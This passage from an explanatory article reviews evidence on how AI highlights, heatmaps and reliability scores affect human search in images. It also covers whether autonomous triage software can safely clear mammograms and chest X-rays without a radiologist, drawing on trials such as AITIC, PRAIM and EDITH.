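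Even a substantial loss on unmarked restaurants would not have made these boxes harmful overall. If the boxes had no effect on unmarked restaurants, the 19-point overall rise implies a gain of about 25 points on the marked ones. To cancel that gain, detection of unmarked restaurants would have had to fall by 79 points. It is very unlikely to have been that high to begin with, because people found only 44% of all the restaurants without help.

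### How much better is shading?

The advantage of shading over boxes is smaller and less certain than the advantage of boxes over nothing. In both experiments, people found significantly more restaurants with shading than with boxes (8 points more in experiment 6 and 5 in experiment 7). But the difference in individual d-prime was borderline (p = 0.057, or 0.045 with another way of smoothing the data). For each display, each person saw only eight photographs with a restaurant and four without, so the individual scores were very noisy.

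In experiment 6, people also took 1.7 seconds longer to clear an empty photograph with shading than with boxes. This delay matters little when most photographs contain a target, but much more when few do. If only one photograph in 100 had a restaurant and people behaved the same way, an analyst using shading instead of boxes would find one more restaurant for roughly every 1,270 photographs searched, and would spend about 35 more minutes on the empty ones. That could be worthwhile in a search for a missile silo, but not in a routine survey.

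Shading's more interesting advantage was with restaurants that scored below 0.5, which hard highlights leave unmarked. People found more of these with shading than with boxes or with no help. But this group includes both restaurants that scored around 0.45, which got a clear tint, and those that scored close to zero, which got almost none. Kneusel and Mozer did not report them separately. Shading may therefore help people find targets that scored just below 0.5 but not those the network fails to recognise, and it could still lead people to neglect the latter.

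The restaurant experiments also varied more than whether the highlights were graded. An outline and a tint look different, cover different amounts of the image and may attract the eyes differently. A score printed beside each box would give the same ranking without shading, but it would not help with places below the threshold.

### Graded rings and marks on request

Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016) graded the mark itself. They asked people to search clusters of coloured dots for one with a particular mixture of colours, and put rings around suspicious clusters. In one version a ring was either present or absent, and in the other it was shaded by confidence. According to Kneusel and Mozer, people did better with the shaded rings. The rings did not tint the clusters, so grading seems to help even when the image stays the same. Using artificial dots let the researchers measure exactly how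 strong the evidence in the image was, but the dots are much less realistic than the restaurant images.

Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, found no such advantage. They asked 50 students to find a T among Ls in 13-layer imitation breast scans, with one of four kinds of help or none. Plain circles and circles with a probability beside them worked about equally well. The two groups given circles had a hit rate 39% higher on average than the other three groups and responded nearly 17 seconds faster. An overall rating of the scan, which did not show where to look, was no better than no help.

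With about ten students per group, the study could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of circle. The task may also have favoured any mark that showed a location, because the hardest part was probably finding the letter among the layers. A probability is more useful when people can see a target but are unsure what it is.

Another group in the same study had to switch on the circles and probabilities for each scan and did no better than students without help. This conflicts with a finding by Hupse and colleagues (2013), cited by Kneusel and Mozer, that radiologists separated cancers from harmless tissue better when they could ask for a program's score than when they used traditional CAD.

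Sabo and Sarno's students, however, switched on all the circles at once, whereas the radiologists asked about places they already found suspicious. A score can help a radiologist decide about a doubtful mass, but a student who can't find the T doesn't know where to ask. Untrained people in *Suspicious minds* also gained nothing from asking about individual places. It's also unclear from Hupse's result whether the score itself helped or whether showing it only on request did, because the new system changed both.

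Scores might also help radiologists dismiss fewer correct marks. Ridley, in *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks*, reported in 2005 that a New York group was working on a CAD system with two levels of suspicion. Shalom Buchbinder, who presented the work, said that radiologists could avoid dismissing some of these marks if they knew how suspicious the software rated each location. This would help only if the software scored cancers higher than most of its false marks.

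### A box around every item

Another approach is to mark everything. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman put yellow boxes around every letter, so people had no unmarked items to neglect.

In earlier online experiments, Li and colleagues showed people each display twice to separate two kinds of miss. Someone can miss a target by chance and find it the next time, or miss it every time because it is too faint. The boxes mainly reduced the second kind, which a second look at the same image would do little to prevent.

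The boxes gave people more places to check, but their effect on speed varied across the later eye-tracking studies. In the first, the boxes did not significantly change how long people took. In the second, which had fewer boxed displays, people took longer to find the clearer targets when there were boxes, but did not find more of these targets.

The researchers had tried two simpler ways of spreading attention, a yellow dot that jumped to random positions and a window that moved across the display in a spiral, but neither reduced misses. Highlights therefore seem to need some information about where the items are.

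That requirement limits the method because a mammogram, unlike a display of 24 letters, has no fixed list of items to box. Software would have to decide which patches of tissue to box, and a cancer in any other patch would again be unmarked. A very low threshold would box nearly everything, but people would then have many more places to check. The experiments also had a target in half of the displays, so they don't show whether people would keep checking every box when targets are rare.

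### Heatmaps and wrong advice

Shading, in the form of a heatmap, can also show which parts of an image led a program to its conclusion. Pesapane's group used heatmaps in the experiment where six breast radiologists received wrong advice on 30% of mammograms. The radiologists read the same 200 examinations three times, first alone, then with the AI's advice, and then with both the advice and a heatmap.

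Radiologists followed wrong AI advice about half as often when they had heatmaps, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The article's title, *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, might suggest that heatmaps made the advice more convincing.

| | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown before their own judgement | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Changed a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice | 33.9% | 17.2% |
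| Least experienced readers: followed wrong advice shown first | 41.7% | 20.0% |

Pesapane's remark that AI "can also make an error more persuasive" was about confident algorithms, not heatmaps. The results suggest that showing radiologists the basis for a recommendation can help them notice when the recommendation is wrong.

The size of that benefit is uncertain. All six radiologists used the heatmaps in the last round, after working with the faulty advice once already. Nobody had told them about the errors, but they may have learned to be more sceptical. At least a month passed between rounds, which limits their memory of particular cases but not what they had learned about the AI. Heatmaps cut the odds of following wrong advice by 44% after statistical adjustment, compared with 62% in the raw counts.

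The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. They shifted the AI's real recommendation by one category. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it still showed the basis for the original recommendation, and radiologists could have noticed the mismatch. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may appear to support the wrong conclusion. Testing this would require cases that the AI got wrong on its own.

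The experiment also provides little evidence about unmarked targets, because the AI's errors were in the category it recommended, not in the areas it highlighted. Heatmaps might help a radiologist question a bright area but make a cancer in a dark area easier to overlook. Even on the errors tested, radiologists followed about one in six wrong recommendations. Pesapane's group suggests that the radiologists may have misread the heatmaps, trusted the AI's confidence despite unclear images, or relied on mental shortcuts when pressed for time.

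### Telling readers when to ignore the software

Thomas Dratsch, who led the earlier experiment with wrong BI-RADS suggestions, told RSNA that showing the probability of each AI output might reduce automation bias. But a probability can mislead if the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A score of 2 out of 100 looks reassuring both when the image gives good reason to rule out cancer and when it shows a kind of cancer the program never learned to recognise.

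Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital tried to address this with software that estimates how reliable its prediction is. Manisha Bahl presented the work at the Radiological Society of North America's conference, which ended on December 3, 2026. The software puts each mammogram into one of three groups. In the first, radiologists can rely on the AI's finding of cancer. In the second, they can rely on its finding of no cancer. In the third, the software advises them to use their own judgement. The groups apply to the whole case and do not mark places in the image.

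The study seems to have involved human readers, because it compared the system with unassisted reading and Bahl called for "larger reader studies". Hall does not say how many took part.

| | Unassisted reading | Standard AI | AI with reliability categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of cleared women who had no cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

A 33-point rise in sensitivity would be a very large improvement, but it is hard to interpret because specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly between the three ways of reading. The study may have been too small to measure those differences well, or the categories may have made readers more willing to call a case suspicious.

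Cancers were also far more common than in screening, since a third of the women cleared in unassisted reading had one. In a screening programme, the software would put most women in the group it labels safe to clear, and a cancer wrongly put there would be as easy to neglect as one without a box. To test whether the categories prevent such misses, researchers would have to count those cancers separately and compare how often radiologists found them with and without the software.

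## Taking the human out: what experts refuse and what they now accept

If marks distort the way people search, one remedy is to let the software search alone. Kneusel and Mozer set that idea aside in 2016 because experts in medicine and remote sensing were not yet "willing or able" to hand over the work. A screening service is unable to hand it over if the software misses too many cancers or the law requires a doctor, and unwilling if its doctors or patients would refuse even accurate and legal software. Better software can make a service able to hand over the work without making it willing.

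By late 2026, companies had European clearance for autonomous triage software, which reports some chest X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The software reports only the images it classifies as clearly normal, and people still read every image in which it detects a possible problem.

### What satellite analysts have handed over

Kneusel and Mozer cite no survey or statement from satellite analysts, so their remark is weak evidence of what those analysts would accept. Analysts were already letting mapping software label whole images, although they often saw the labeled image beside the original photograph.

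A few wrong pixels barely change a land-use map, but in a search for rare objects, overlooking one missile silo can defeat the purpose. Accuracy was also a problem, at least with the software of the time. Kneusel and Mozer's own network was worse at telling restaurants from other places than the untrained people who used its highlights.

### Is the software good enough alone?

In mammography, whether software can take over from people depends on whom it would replace. Many European programmes have two people read each mammogram, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, concluded that software compares well with one radiologist but can't match such a team.

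*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up to catch cancers that appeared later. The program detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

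By this measure, American clinics should find it easier than European ones to hand mammogram reading over to AI, since only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States. But the FDA has not cleared Transpara, the program that Johns Hopkins uses, to work without a radiologist, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the program.

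Software also can't read every image. In the Scottish GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 10.4% of the mammograms sent to the AI fell outside what it was designed to read. A coding error in an old computer system kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI. A service that replaced its human readers with AI would still need some of them for these women.

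### Different mistakes

A stronger argument for keeping people is that they and the software miss different cancers. Google's program found 25% of the interval cancers, which human readers had cleared at screening. In GEMINI, the AI helped staff find 11 cancers beyond the 106 that routine screening caught. Conversely, readers working alone in Taib's test found 71% of the cancers that the program missed.

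With the program's help, those readers found only 39%. It makes sense for both a reader and a program to look when they make different mistakes, but the benefit shrinks if the reader's search depends on what the program has marked. More of that benefit would remain if the program read separately and a person settled any disagreement.

Settling disagreements takes work, though. In a trial of AI for chest X-rays at five NHS hospitals, the AI and the radiologist differed on 30% of 93,326 images, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. Experts resolved the differences in about 28,000 reviews. A service that brings in software because it has too few radiologists may not have the staff for a second opinion on every image.

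The argument is also weaker for images that the software scores as very low risk. Few of them come from women with cancer, so a human reader can add little.

### When the scanner changes

Software that did well in a study can do worse in a clinic with different scanners or patients. Google's researchers had to recalibrate the threshold when they moved from old mammograms to a live test at 12 NHS sites, because the new images differed too much from the old ones. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* is both the title and the main finding of a Swiss study.

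A tired radiologist affects only the images he or she reads, but a software fault can affect every woman screened at a site until somebody notices. If a person also reads each image, that reader may still catch some of the cancers the software misses.

The usual reply is that a service can monitor the software. This should work well for a sudden change, such as a new scanner that doubles the share of images scored as low risk, but it works less well for a modest rise in missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 7.3 cancers per 1,000. If the software began wrongly clearing a tenth of those cancers, the site would find about 13 a month instead of 15. It would typically take more than two years to distinguish that shortfall from chance. Checking a random sample of the cleared images by hand could reveal some problems sooner, but cancers are so rare among those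 images that the sample would have to be very large.

### Who answers for a miss

When a radiologist signs a report, the patient knows who made the decision. It is less clear who would be responsible for a cancer missed in a mammogram that nobody read. It could be the company, the screening service or the officials who approved the arrangement. ScreenPoint warns that doctors should not base patient decisions solely on Transpara's analysis, which leaves responsibility with the doctor. A hospital that ignored the warning would be using the product outside its approved purpose.

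A radiologist's signature is only a partial safeguard. A radiologist who quickly clears an image because it has no marks is as accountable as one who searches it thoroughly, but protects the patient much less. Accountability is therefore a reason to decide in advance who is liable, not evidence that a human reader catches more cancers.

The law is also an obstacle in Germany's screening programme, where a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. A European certificate lets a company sell its product but doesn't change that guideline.

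From August 2, 2028, the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI in medical devices, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Oversight could mean that a person reads each image, which would rule out autonomous triage, or that people monitor the system's overall performance and can switch it off, which would allow it.

### What doctors and patients say

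The Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, supports AI as an aid to doctors. Its president at the time, Katharine Halliday, called expert clinical oversight "essential" in the college's *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*. Her successor, Stephen Harden, praised a lung cancer pilot in *RCR responds to AI and robotic pilot to detect lung cancer* (2026) as an example of what AI could do "when used to assist highly trained doctors". Neither ruled out autonomous triage in these statements, but both assumed that doctors would stay closely involved.

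Self-interest could also make radiologists unwilling. In Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, a radiologist who worked on the Google research said colleagues should not see the software as a threat to their livelihood, because it would free them for work such as biopsies. An article in the New Statesman (2025) argued that the productivity gains from replacing doctors were driving the push for AI in British breast screening.

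The Royal College of Radiologists doubts that those gains will come soon. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, it warned that AI-assisted screening would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The chest X-ray trial gives this caution some support. Moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue barely changed the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis (44 days against 46), because most of the delay came after the report. Breast screening may benefit more, since so much of the work is reading normal mammograms.

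Few women refuse AI when they have to opt out to avoid it. In GEMINI, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out. This is weak evidence of whether women would accept a mammogram that no person reads. The study added AI to routine screening, and those who didn't opt out may include women who hadn't read the leaflet or had no strong view.

In *Responding to the Department of Health and Social Care's plans*, Claire Rowney, chief executive of the charity Breast Cancer Now, called government support for the research "hugely encouraging" but said the screening programme had fundamental problems to fix first.

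### The Spanish trial

The AITIC trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026, tested what happens when radiologists stop reading low-risk mammograms. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues enrolled 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 at a screening unit in Córdoba. The design and main results below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

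The researchers applied two strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read them without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. It automatically labelled those scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
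| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found by this strategy only | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers, but it also recalled about 220 more women. That is roughly seven extra recalls per extra cancer, far fewer than the 157 Fenton's team had estimated for film CAD. The strategy still failed the trial's test for recalls, which rose by 14.8% in relative terms when the limit was 5%. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto incorrectly reports that the recall rate passed.

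All 228 cancers were in the images that radiologists read with the software's help, so the extra detections did not come from leaving images unread. Labelling the other 19,917 examinations as normal saved work but could only reduce detection, and it missed 11 cancers that the standard strategy found. A third strategy, in which two radiologists read every image with AI, would have shown how much the triage reduced detection.

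ScreenPoint compares these 11 cancers, which were in images nobody read, with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI. The AI strategy also missed 13 cancers in images that radiologists read with AI, so the fair comparison is 24 with 54. More than half of the AI strategy's known misses were therefore in images that radiologists had read. The software may have misled them, but any two pairs of radiologists will disagree about some faint cancers, so the 13 misses are not proof of over-reliance.

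The results also depended on the type of image. The AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than the standard strategy with ordinary digital mammography, but about the same number with tomosynthesis. Nine of the 11 cancers in the unread group were in tomosynthesis scans. A clinic that uses only tomosynthesis would save just as much work but could expect a smaller benefit for patients.

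The extra cancers also varied in importance. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, the category that Feig and Fenton disagreed about. Some of the additional women diagnosed may have been cured early, but others may have had treatment they didn't need.

### What happens to a cancer nobody reads

If no one reads a mammogram, no one can find a cancer in it at that screening. In AITIC, all the women also had standard reading, so the 11 women with cancer whose mammograms the software cleared did not have to wait for a diagnosis. In a service that used triage to decide which mammograms to read, they would have received a normal result, and their cancers could have gone unnoticed until they caused symptoms or until the next screening two years later.

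Eleven is also a minimum, because some of the cleared women may have had cancers that two radiologists missed as well. The trial could not compare interval cancers between the strategies because it applied both to every woman.

Two simulations suggest smaller losses. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes one by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues that used a cautious threshold. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes another that used 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations from Norway.

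| | Reading saved | Screen-detected cancers left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz simulation | 17% | 1% |
| Norwegian simulation | About 70% | 2.7% |
| AITIC | 63.6% | 5.6% (11 of 198) |

The table shows that a service can reduce the loss by clearing fewer images. It doesn't prove that triage performs worse in practice than in simulations, because the programs, images and thresholds differed. The threshold has the same role in triage as in hard highlighting, but no person sees an image that triage wrongly clears.

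To prevent these losses, two radiologists would have to read all 19,917 low-risk examinations, making 39,834 readings to find 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. According to ScreenPoint, 91% of these cancers, which must mean ten of the 11, had been detected by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader would therefore have flagged about six on average and missed the other five.

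### What the remaining readers gain

Triage also makes cancer more common among the images people still read. Jeremy Wolfe gives the example of a service where 0.4% of mammograms contain cancer. If software correctly clears half of the mammograms, the prevalence among the rest doubles to 0.8%. The increase was larger in AITIC, where about 0.8% of all the women had a known cancer, compared with 2.1% of those whose images went to radiologists in the AI strategy.

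People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so having a higher proportion of cancers in the images radiologists read could make up for some of the cancers lost in the unread images. The radiologists in the AI strategy read images containing 241 known cancers. Finding 11 more of those, an improvement of 4.6 percentage points, would offset the 11 lost in the unread images.

Wolfe's early experiment with hidden tools gives a very rough idea of whether that is realistic. Misses fell from 30% at 1% prevalence to 16% at 10%. If they fell by the same number of points with each doubling of prevalence, going from 0.8% to 2.1% would reduce them by about six points, which would be just enough. But the participants were not radiologists, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds in mammography over such a small change in prevalence.

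The best evidence from radiologists comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), but it compared much more extreme conditions. Radiologists missed far fewer of the same cancers in a test session, where prevalence was 50%, than in a clinic's ordinary work. Knowing that it was a test could also have changed how they searched. AITIC can't isolate the effect of prevalence either, because its readers got AI help at the same time as cancer became more common among the cases they read.

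Even if the gain fully offset the loss, it would go to women whose images already looked suspicious enough to keep, not to those whose cancers the software cleared.

### Chest X-rays in 2022

Chest radiography accepted reports without a radiologist before mammography did. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European clearance for ChestLink, which writes the final report itself when it classifies a chest X-ray as free of abnormalities with high confidence. *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022) reports that the company expected the software to handle 15% to 40% of a department's daily reports, depending on the type of institution.

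Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives disagreement between radiologists as one reason ChestLink reports only on healthy patients. A report on a sick patient has to describe and interpret what is wrong, and two good radiologists may do so differently. They are more likely to agree that a plainly healthy chest is healthy.

Oxipit's evidence came from its own pilots. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* gives the company's figures of more than 500,000 X-rays, 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. A sensitivity of 99% still means missing one abnormal X-ray in 100, so the claim of no clinically relevant errors depends on who decided which errors were relevant. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the consultancy Hardian Health called the clearance a significant breakthrough but preferred the term "partial autonomy".

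Oxipit described ChestLink as the first approved imaging AI to make diagnoses autonomously, but IDx-DR, an American eye-screening program, had a better claim. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, with no clinician interpreting the result. IDx-DR took over the whole search for that one disease, whereas ChestLink checks for many diseases but acts alone only on images it finds normal.

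### Mammograms in 2026

On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certificate covers organised screening of women without symptoms. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal.

Vara attributes the certificate mainly to its monitoring system, ATMON, and says the algorithm's accuracy had not been the main obstacle. ATMON sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in scanners, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls. If these measures move outside their set limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading. Six months earlier, Elías-Cabot and colleagues had asked for similar safeguards, calling automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI "necessary steps" before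 anyone used such a system (*Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Radiology Business).

A site can fall back on full reading only if it still has enough radiologists to do it and they have stayed in practice. A service that cut its staff to match the reduced workload would lose this safeguard.

The Next Web gave the announcement the closest outside scrutiny, pointing out that the main study behind the certificate, PRAIM, did not test autonomous triage. PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites, and radiologists read 260,739 of the examinations with AI support. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

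That result supports using Vara's software as an aid, but it doesn't show how many cancers would go unread if the software worked alone, which is the figure a screening service most needs. AITIC provides such a figure, but for a competitor's program. The Next Web did not consider the certificate unsound, since an official assessor had reviewed the product, although Vara has not said which assessor.

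Adoption will probably be slow. Vara says that screening programmes will not switch "tomorrow", and AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that use depends on national guidelines. Vara estimates that at least half of Germany's screening programme already runs on its software, but the German guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram.

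### Britain keeps a reader

The largest new trial, EDITH, is more cautious. It launched on November 23, 2026, and will involve about 660,000 women at some 30 British screening centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes the trial's three groups, to which researchers randomly assign whole clinic days.

| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
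|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then AI |
| AI triage | AI, then one person if the risk is low or two if it is high |

At least one person reads every image in all three groups, and at least two people make the final decision about cancer. Even a complete success would therefore support replacing only one of the two readers, as MASAI's triage did for most women. Women can refuse AI before or during their appointment, and two people then read their images without it, according to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

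EDITH also sets a limit of two additional recalls per 1,000 women, while the Spanish strategy in AITIC produced seven. But EDITH's researchers count one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, and AITIC found that many.

Keeping one person on the low-risk images is probably safer than leaving them unread, but that person has a very hard job. If EDITH's programs sort images as Transpara did in Córdoba, only about one low-risk mammogram in 1,800 will contain a known cancer, and the reader will know that the AI has called the image low risk. Both the rarity of cancer and the label could make the reader less thorough. Such readings still have some value, since the radiologists at Johns Hopkins found eight cancers among low-risk women.

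EDITH should help measure their value. The researchers plan to record how readers' performance varies with the AI's threshold, the length of each batch and the time spent reading. They will also count interval cancers over three years, including those that both the software and its human reader missed.
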